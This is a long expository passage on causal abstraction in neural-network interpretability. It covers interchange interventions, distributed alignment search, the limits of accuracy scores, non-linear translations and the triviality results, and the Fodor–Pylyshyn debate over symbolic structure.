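The network for the pairs task is small enough to check. Two units in its first hidden layer compare the faces, x₁ and x₂, by computing x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Two more compare the shapes, x₃ and x₄, by computing x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃. Each unit then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with 0.

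Let d₁ be the sum of the first two units and d₂ the sum of the other two. The second hidden layer computes d₁ − d₂, d₂ − d₁, d₁ and d₂, again with negative results replaced by 0. The output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up and applies ReLU. Its value is therefore

max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)).

A positive output means "different" and an output of 0 means "same".

We match each input with one item, the first two hidden units with B₁, the next two with B₂, and the output with C. B₁ and B₂ are each 1 when their own two units are equal. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the symbolic model.

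We can now use an interchange intervention to test whether the third and fourth hidden units play the role of B₂. We run the network on a base input but set these two units to the values they have on a source input. In the table, the base is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source is (0, 0, 1, 0).

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Symbolic model (B₁, B₂, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01, "different" | 0, 1, 0 |
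| Source | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01, "different" | 1, 0, 0 |
| Base with second pair's units from source | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98, cut to 0, "same" | 0, 0, 1 |

The base and the source both give "different", but the combination gives "same". The symbolic model predicts this, because two mismatched pairs count as alike. If the third and fourth units held a final answer, moving them from one "different" run to another could not have produced "same".

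The network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source. All of them give the predicted output, because the first hidden layer affects the output only through d₁ and d₂. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) built a similar network by hand for three different shapes. It has 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two sources. They confirmed with code that the network matched the symbolic model.

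They also show that any such grouping combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values. In the small network, we drop the second hidden layer, merge each pair of hidden units into one variable, and treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "mismatch".

The match holds only for a certain range of inputs. With items of 0 and 1, the weights of −0.99 aren't needed, since |d₁ − d₂| already gives the right answer. The weights matter if items can be other numbers. The pairs (5, 2) and (9, 8) differ by 3 and by 1. Neither pair has equal items, so the answer should be "same", and the network gives that answer because its output, 2 − 0.99 × 4, is negative. But if one difference is more than 199 times the other, the output becomes positive and the network wrongly answers "different".

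The match also holds only for some internal states. Suppose we set the third and fourth hidden units to (1, 1) on an input where both pairs match. These units are equal, so by our rule B₂ is 1 and the answer should be "same". The network outputs 0.02, which means "different". No input puts the units in this state, so the usual solution is to leave the rule undefined there. The models then have to match only on internal states that arise from real inputs, a weaker condition that *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls interchange abstraction. Interchange interventions with one source per variable use only such states.

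### Translation before grouping

A trained network is unlikely to reserve two units for each pair, because training tends to spread several quantities over the same units, as in the code that stored *a* + *b* in one unit and *a* − *b* in the other. In such a network, no grouping of units will match the symbolic model, even if the network uses the same quantities as the model.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "*p* and *q*". It has two hidden units, which hold the two inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

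- h₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
- h₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, and it is right on all four inputs. In one test, the base input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the source input is *p* = 1, *q* = 1. If the first unit stood for *p*, replacing its value with the one from the source should change the output to "true". But the source value is 0.60 and the second unit stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is still "false".

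The quantity *p* lies along a direction and can be recovered as 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂. Adding 0.94 to the first unit and 0.34 to the second changes *p* from 0 to 1 and leaves *q* alone. The units become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network correctly answers "true". The network already contained the right variables, but the first test failed because it checked only single units.

A translation is an invertible change of variables, so it loses no information. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing a computation if some permitted translation of the system, followed by grouping, yields a model that meets the matching condition. They call this relation abstraction under translation.

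Another of their examples shows why it matters which translations are permitted. A circuit for the pairs task has one wire for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer, which it computes directly from all four items. No wire carries whether the second pair matches, but the two wires together determine it. If the first pair matches, the second matches exactly when the final answer is "same", and if the first pair doesn't match, the second matches exactly when the answer is "different". A translation can therefore turn this circuit into the symbolic model, although many people would hesitate to say that the circuit compares the second pair. The corresponding interventions on the circuit are also awkward. To make the first pair count as mismatched, one must set the first wire to "no match" and also rewire the second so that it gives "same" exactly when the second pair doesn't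 match.

Unrestricted translations between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can fit almost any algorithm to a network that solves the task. Researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore state which translations they allow. Most allow only linear ones, such as rotations, often because later parts of a network can easily use information that lies along a direction.

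### Learning the rotation

In the two-unit example, we could work out the rotation from the weights. A layer with hundreds of units has too many possible rotations to try by hand. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds a rotation by gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment used to train networks.

Researchers first write down a symbolic model and choose a variable in it, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions *k* in which to look for the variable. They then collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, they run the symbolic model on the base with the variable's value taken from the source, and record the answer. This answer is the target. The network goes through the corresponding intervention, which changes its activation on the base input to

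h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).

R is a table of *k* perpendicular directions. R h gives the activation's values along these directions, and Rᵀ turns values along them back into a change in the activation. The formula replaces the base's values along the *k* directions with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The search adjusts R to bring the network's answers closer to the targets, while the network's weights and the symbolic model stay fixed.

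The result is a score called interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of interventions after which the network and the symbolic model give the same output. The score for interventions that have no effect depends on the task. In the pairs task, if pairs match half the time, half the sources have the same value of B₂ as the base. The right answer doesn't change for those sources, so a useless set of directions scores about 0.5.

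Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the pairs task, with random vectors for the objects. The networks answered perfectly, even for objects they had not seen in training. The researchers then looked for B₁ and B₂ in the first hidden layer. A search through groups of neighbouring units scored 0.60 at best. The grouping of units closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, and the rotation itself scored up to 1.00.

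This experiment bears on whether distributed representations are compatible with a symbolic level of description. Groups of units did not match the symbolic model, but the same activations matched it after a rotation. At least in this case, spreading the variables over many units made the symbolic description harder to find but did not remove it. However, the networks were small and did only one task. The scores are also the best of three searches, and the researchers measured them on the same pairs they had used to find the rotation.

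Two further checks make the result more convincing. The first used a different symbolic model, which stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. This model also solves the task perfectly, but it scored only about 0.5 on the trained networks, so solving the task does not guarantee a high score. The second check tested whether the directions for "the first pair matches" held that relation or only the identities of the two objects, from which later layers could work it out. A search within those directions for the first object's identity also scored about 0.5, which suggests that the network stored the relation without the objects.

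The second check had a different outcome for BERT, a Google model that the same researchers studied after it had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. With "not" in both sentences, the implication runs the other way. Their symbolic model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"). Using distributed alignment search, they found both variables in BERT's ninth layer with a score of 1.00. But when they searched within the directions for the second variable, they found the identities of the individual words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98, so BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. A perfect score for a variable therefore may not show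 whether the network has already computed the variable or has only stored the information needed to compute it.

The search can also raise the score of a network that has learned nothing, if the hidden layer is large enough. On untrained networks that guessed at random, it could not raise the score when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Researchers who report a high score for a very large layer should therefore compare it with the score for an untrained network of the same size.

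Later work applied distributed alignment search to language models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model from Stanford. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares several methods for finding a given variable in language models. Distributed alignment search did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. Distributed alignment search had an advantage in this comparison because it learns from the symbolic model's answers, while a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without any hypothesis about the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components brought substantial improvements in a competition based on the same benchmark, so rotations may not always be enough.

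Distributed alignment search also needs someone to propose the algorithm first. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this limits the method to tasks for which researchers can write down a complete algorithm. The method can't show that a network uses a procedure nobody has thought of.

### What an imperfect score means

Language models rarely match a symbolic model exactly, so approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it using a measure of how similar two results are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the similarities. For interchange intervention accuracy, the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the summary is the average. The summary could instead be the worst case, in which case a network that disagrees with the symbolic model on one intervention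 in a hundred would score 0 rather than 0.99.

The score is an average, so it depends on which interventions researchers average over. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the example of a test that swaps each of several variables at random. If each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, most tests change little. At 50%, the tests are much more severe, so a score from one setting doesn't show how well the description would score in the other. The score is also subject to sampling error. By the standard bound that Asiaee uses, researchers need about 4,600 interventions to know a score to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, and that confidence level holds only if they fix the number in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good.

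A score of 0.78 means that, for these inputs and interventions, the network's output agreed with the symbolic model's 78% of the time. It doesn't mean that the network implements 78% of the algorithm, or the whole algorithm with some noise. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a case where both readings are wrong. They trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", where each letter stands for a simple comparison between symbols in the input. At one place in the seventh layer, the variable for the final answer scored about 0.78.

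To find out why, they tested which inputs could exchange their values at that place without any disagreement, and looked for large sets in which every pair could do so. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already measured partial success by the size of the largest such set. In one set, "*p* and *q*" was nearly always false, so the final answer was simply *r*, and in the other, "*p* and *q*" was true. The place held *r*, not the final answer. A short calculation supports this. If *p*, *q* and *r* are independent and each true half the time, a place that holds only *r* should score about 0.81 when tested for the final answer, which is close to what they found.

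Li and colleagues then added a variable for "*p* and *q*", found it elsewhere in the network, and repeated the procedure to separate *p* from *q*. The resulting model also shows that the network used "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" rather than "(*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*)", although the two algorithms always give the same answers.

The same method showed where a hypothesis about Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, fails. The prompts listed ten short facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the fact's position in the list. Swapping values between two inputs had the predicted effect in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The hypothesis worked well for the first three facts and the last one but poorly for the six in between, a difference that the average score does not show.

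A high score on a subset of inputs can also be very weak evidence for a description. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, Li and colleagues looked for directions that encode which language people speak in a city. The overall score was 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Exchanging the languages of two cities that share a language should change nothing, so even an intervention with no effect would pass. Only the tests that exchange one language for another are informative, and most of those failed.

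A perfect score can be uninformative for a similar reason. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, and tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. A causal model whose only intermediate variable is the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, but it doesn't specify the order in which the network adds the numbers. Tests of more specific hypotheses showed that the three numbers were still separate up to layer 4 and that the network had added them all by layer 11. In between, every partial sum had an intermediate score. The highest was for *x* + *y*, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use *x*, but not *z*, when it processes *y*.

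Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, so they combined the hypotheses into a model that uses one partial sum for some inputs, another for others, and none for the rest. A combined model can score higher by explaining fewer inputs, and one that explains no inputs scores perfectly. The researchers report both the score and the share of inputs that the model explains. At every level of accuracy, the combined models explained more inputs than any single hypothesis.

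People sometimes claim too much from a high score, even on a detailed hypothesis. The score compares only outputs, so it doesn't directly check that each intermediate variable has the value the symbolic model predicts. *PLOT* (2026) treats a high score as support for the match on the tested pairs, not as proof of an exact abstraction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for refusals. If changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, researchers may conclude that the change has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the one mechanism behind refusal or that the change will work against new prompts designed to get around it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for the claim that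 a network implements an algorithm.

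## When a mapping between levels proves too little

Every test in the theory of causal abstraction relies on a mapping from the states of a network to the variables of an algorithm, and researchers have to decide which mappings to allow. Philosophers faced the same decision decades ago, when Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough.

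A traffic-light program goes from red to green, from green to amber, and from amber back to red. A stone in the morning sun gets slightly warmer every minute, so its physical state keeps changing. We can label its state at nine o'clock "red", its state a minute later "green", the next one "amber" and the one after that "red" again. Under these labels, the stone goes through the program's states in the right order, so it runs the program if such a mapping is all that running a program requires.

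Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires more than a sequence of labels. In his account, which Geiger and colleagues build on, a computation's state has several components, and each needs its own part of the physical system. These parts must also affect one another as the program's rules require, even in situations that never arise. If pressing a pedestrian's button turns the light red, then at any moment there must be something one could do to the stone that would put it in a "red" state, which labels attached afterwards don't provide. Causal abstraction includes both requirements, because it involves intervening on separate variables to find out what would happen if they had other values.

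### Every algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these requirements do not rule out trivial matches if the translation can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts meet this condition.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
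- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the later layers give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some translation. The match covers ordinary runs and all interventions that use values from real inputs.

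The proof constructs the translation, and the pairs task is small enough to show how. Suppose a trained network has a layer of two units that gives a different activation for each of the 16 inputs. (The hand-built network would not work, because two smiles and two frowns put it in the same state.) We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their items as binary digits, so that (1, 0, 1, 1) is input 11 and (0, 0, 1, 0) is input 2. The translation then maps the activation for input 11 to the code (11, 11), the activation for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Either half of a code identifies the input, so a lookup table can convert the first half into B₂, the variable for whether the second pair matches.

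An intervention can produce a code that no input does. For example, if the base is input 11 and the source is input 2, replacing the first half gives (2, 11). No input uses this code, so we can choose which activation it stands for. Neither the second pair in input 2 nor the first pair in input 11 matches, so the algorithm's answer is "same". We therefore let (2, 11) stand for an unused activation that makes the later layers answer "same". Once we have chosen activations this way for all 240 mixed codes, every interchange intervention on B₂ gives the predicted answer.

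The same method works even though a language model has infinitely many possible inputs. A small enough change to an activation doesn't change the answer, so a whole region of activations produces each answer. Such a region contains more points than there are whole numbers, so there is always an unused activation available.

Matching the network to a rival algorithm takes only a different lookup table and different choices for the mixed codes. In each match, the network only keeps the inputs apart and has some activations that lead to each answer, while the lookup table does the comparing. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. Geiger and colleagues consider it a stronger triviality argument than the older ones, because it meets the causal conditions that philosophers had added to block them.

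The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs, but the proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, which no chip has. The third assumption also fails if a language model can never make certain tokens its most likely choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

### Alignments to untrained networks

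A translation that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for some. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network (one that can also run backwards) and varied its size.

On small networks trained for the pairs task, rotations gave much lower scores for B₁ and B₂ in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the reversible network gave scores close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used rotations alone might have concluded that the trained network holds these variables only in its early layers, but the stronger search removes the evidence for that. Even on networks with random weights, the largest reversible networks scored above 80%, compared with about 50% for a useless set of directions.

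The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. One variable in the proposed algorithm records whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the reversible networks also aligned the algorithm with smaller models, and aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. Perfect alignment therefore can't be evidence that a model uses the algorithm, since an untrained model can't do the task.

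Simpler translations worked better as the model trained. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training, while networks with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. The score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

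Some translations were very hard to learn. The theorem suggests that a perfect translation should exist even for the rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the reversible network stayed at about 50%. Further experiments indicated that the hidden layers did contain the first object's identity and that the reversible network was too small to use it. A limited search can therefore still reject some algorithms in practice, but a larger reversible network could accept them, so the rejection is not a fact about the model under study.

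The translations for Pythia also scored low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during the search. Much of what the reversible network had learned was evidently about particular names.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but those who allow more have no principled place to stop. Researchers never settled a similar dispute about probes. A complex probe can learn the task itself instead of finding what the network computed, and researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

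### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can find too many explanations even without elaborate translations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

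A search for circuits, meaning parts of a network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, found 85 perfect ones. The units of each circuit could be read as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", in about 536 ways on average, with the activations always agreeing with the gates. Across all the circuits, there were 45,543 such readings.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. An algorithm can compute "exclusive or" as "*a* or *b*, but not both", for example, or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". They tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network used or where its variables were.

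As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

These totals probably overstate the practical disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations. The task also constrains explanations only loosely, because "exclusive or" has just four distinct inputs and a reading has to fit only the activations they produce. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But when they trained a network on a larger task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone still contained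 3,209 valid circuits.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because several candidates can be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more unit. They consider that it may be wrong to require a unique explanation, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

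Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can distinguish explanations that fit the results of all earlier interventions.

One can also compare networks without naming the algorithm. Sun and Toneva make variants of a network by changing components that its behaviour doesn't depend on. They ask whether a second network's activations resemble those of the variants as closely as the original network's do. To check the method, they wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged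 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. On the task of naming the recipient, agreement averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

This method can show that two models work alike even when nobody knows how either works. However, it measures resemblance by how well a linear map converts one model's activations into the other's, so researchers must still decide which mappings to allow.

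### Features that depend on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for features. An autoencoder's directions form a dictionary for describing activations, and researchers choose its size before training. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features often replace a single broad one, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. The method does not show which dictionary contains the units the model itself uses.

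Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence against some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would converge on a complete list of features that don't break down any further. They used a technique they call stitching to show that the lists are incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

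Training the same kind of autoencoder again can also change the list of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of independently trained autoencoders by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual features were often unstable but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A subspace, such as a plane, is the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions. Different directions can describe the same subspace, just as two surveyors could describe the same field with axes that run north and east or with axes that run north-east and north-west.

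If this result holds generally, the claim that a particular plane contains certain information is better supported than the claim that one line in the plane is a basic unit. But the evidence comes from training the autoencoder repeatedly, so it doesn't show that separately trained language models share these subspaces.

Describing each feature in a dictionary doesn't make the dictionary unique. Researchers often have a language model write the descriptions, then test whether each one predicts when its feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

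### Which mappings to allow

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear translations. A rotation can't give every input a unique value in every coordinate and then map the mixed codes arbitrarily, so the construction in the proof fails. Later layers can also use linear codes easily, and the Pythia results give the restriction some further support, since the scores for rotations tracked the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say that they can't justify it formally. In some cases, a rotation's score was higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation itself may also contribute to the score.

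How much this restriction matters depends on how networks encode information. Researchers have found that some language models place the days of the week around a circle and represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Linear methods may still work on these multi-dimensional encodings. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the activation. One can then replace Monday with Thursday by exchanging both coordinates in that plane at once.

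Csordás and colleagues found a harder case in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. They trained the networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's order of magnitude. To use made-up numbers, a symbol in first place might add 1 along its direction, and the same symbol in second place 0.1. If *a* occurs in both places, the value along its direction is 1.1. Swapping this value with one from another sequence changes the information about both places. No rotation puts the two places on separate axes, so a search restricted to rotations would miss variables that the network uses.

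The evidence from other networks is less clear. Li and colleagues reported a non-linear representation of the Othello board, but Nanda and colleagues later found a way to read the board linearly. Geiger and colleagues say nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong, but some of that evidence concerns circles and helices, so part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. For now, linear maps seem a reasonable default for language models, as long as researchers don't treat a failed linear search as proof that a variable is absent.

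Another reply is to require natural vehicles. The serial numbers in the proof seem artificial, as does the two-wire circuit for the pairs task, in which setting one variable means rewiring part of the circuit. But it is hard to say what makes a vehicle natural. Many philosophers hold that we should learn from a causal explanation how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. Geiger and colleagues point out that even a contrived translation provides this information perfectly for the interventions it covers. Anyone who rejects it as unnatural needs a further standard.

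A theory of content could supply that standard if it fixed what internal states represent before anyone proposed an algorithm. Researchers could then reject any mapping that gives a state the wrong content. The functionalist view described earlier can't do this alone, because it derives an intermediate state's content from that state's causal role. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, its states have too many causal roles and therefore too many contents.

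Harding's criteria don't obviously help either. Each serial number carries all the information about the input, and exchanging serial numbers changes the output in the predicted way, so the contrived vehicle seems to pass the tests for both information and use. Objecting that later layers don't decode serial numbers brings back the demand for natural vehicles. No independent theory of content is accepted widely enough to decide such cases.

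### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition, under which a network can implement many algorithms, but they argue that some true claims of implementation explain little. People usually want an explanation to cover behaviour they have not yet observed. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we think she compares each pair and then compares the results, we expect her to solve it with arrows that point up or down too. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. If we had explained her answers with a lookup table, we would have no such expectation, because the table has no entry for an arrow.

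Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether known variables help predict when a language model will be right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, one of which was to say whether a price lay between two others. They used rotations to locate the relevant variables on ordinary prompts, then changed details that should make no difference, such as replacing dollars with lira or using names from another language.

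Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether a model's answer to a new prompt is correct without needing the right answer. They copy the value of a variable from the run on this prompt into runs on several older prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts that its answer to the new prompt is correct.

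They compared it with the probability the model gives to its own output, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the prompt's last token. Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Prices, ordinary prompts | Prices, changed currency | Recipient, ordinary prompts | Recipient, names from another language |
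|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe for correctness | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe did best on ordinary price questions. After the currency changed, it was not much better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation did almost as well as before. Across ten kinds of change, counterfactual simulation scored best on eight and improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods.

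Counterfactual simulation did less well where researchers knew less about the algorithm. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to abstract algebra, which share little except their format. On ordinary MMLU prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, while the model's own probability scored 0.810.

The experiment supports using prediction as a test, but it doesn't show that prediction would single out one algorithm. Huang and colleagues used algorithms that earlier work had already supported, and they allowed only linear maps. They did not compare these algorithms with rivals that scored equally well, or with the kind of translation that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models. They also predicted only whether an answer would be right, not what the model would say when it was wrong.

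Huang and colleagues' results show that testing how well a location predicts the model's behaviour adds information beyond its interchange intervention accuracy. Locations with higher accuracy generally gave better predictions on ordinary prompts, but this relation no longer held as accuracy approached 1. Some locations in early layers had strong causal effects but gave poor predictions on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest choosing the location that better predicts the model's behaviour when two have similar accuracy.

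## Whether vectors leave room for symbols: three positions

A test of causal abstraction can show that a network has a variable for whether two faces match. That doesn't make the variable a symbol, because it doesn't have to combine with anything. Symbols can recur in different combinations, as "cats" does in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and symbolic rules depend on how the symbols are arranged. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether a state spread over many numbers can contain symbols. Eliminativists think networks work without them. Implementationalists think a capable network implements a symbol system exactly, and limitivists think it only approximates one.

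### What a symbolic level requires

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, set out strict requirements in 1988. Jerry Fodor was a philosopher who had argued since the 1970s that people think in an inner language. The requirements come to three:

- Discrete constituents: some representations are simple and others are built from them. What a complex representation means depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged.
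- Rules sensitive to form: an operation applies to every representation with a certain structure. A rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works whether P is a single letter or a long formula.
- Constituents that are present and active: whenever the whole occurs, its parts occur too, and the physical states that encode the parts and their arrangement make the system behave as it does.

A machine can follow a rule because of how it is built, even if the rule isn't written down anywhere in it.

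Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The second is a small network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The label "A and B" contains the letter A, but the node it names has no part that stands for A. Changing the labels would not affect how the network runs. The network would also need a separate connection to infer C from "C and D", which the first machine can do with the same rule.

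Replacing each node with a pattern over many units would not change this. A network might represent a cup by a set of features that includes "has a handle". That feature is part of an analysis of what cups are, but it is not a constituent in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". So for Fodor and Pylyshyn, a representation can be distributed without having constituents.

### The systematicity argument

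Fodor and Pylyshyn start their main argument from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. People who learned a language from a phrase book would lack it, because they could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

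Thought also seems systematic, apparently even in creatures that don't speak. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

They explain this by saying the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. If thoughts had no parts, being able to think one would not imply being able to think the other, just as understanding "rabbit" does not imply understanding "tree". They see no other explanation, and conclude that mental representations have constituents and that the mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level where it represents things.

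The argument works only if systematicity is a fact that needs explaining. Queloz points out in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* that Fodor considered it an empirical fact, since a mind that could think only one of the two thoughts is conceivable but doesn't seem to exist. Other philosophers consider it part of what it means to have a thought. If a robot could say "the cat is on the mat" but could do nothing with "the mat is on the cat", they would doubt that it was thinking about cats and mats at all. On that view, the absence of such minds is partly due to how we use the word "thought", which leaves less for constituents to explain.

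Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could be systematic. One could use a network to build a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. *Systematicity redux* presents the resulting challenge as a dilemma: a theory based on networks is inadequate if it can't explain systematic thought, and it is not an alternative to symbols if it does so by implementing a symbol system. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, agree that a network that merely implemented a symbol system would not be an alternative, because its units and weights would add nothing to our understanding of cognition.

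Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumes connectionists avoid structured representations, although several had already tried to build such representations into networks. In their view, structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

The dilemma is also less threatening to people who study trained networks than it was to people who wanted a new theory of the mind. If a language model turned out to implement a symbol system, that would be a discovery, because nobody would have put the system there by hand. Researchers would want to know which symbols and rules it contains. The discovery would also be convenient, because they could then state explanations exactly in symbols.

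### Networks without symbols

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, psychologists who led the revival of neural networks in the 1980s, thought that much rule-like behaviour does not require rules that operate on symbols. Their best-known example, from 1986, is a network that turns the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start to say "goed" or "wented", and later return to "went". The traditional explanation for these errors is that children have learned the rule "add *-ed*" and apply it too widely.

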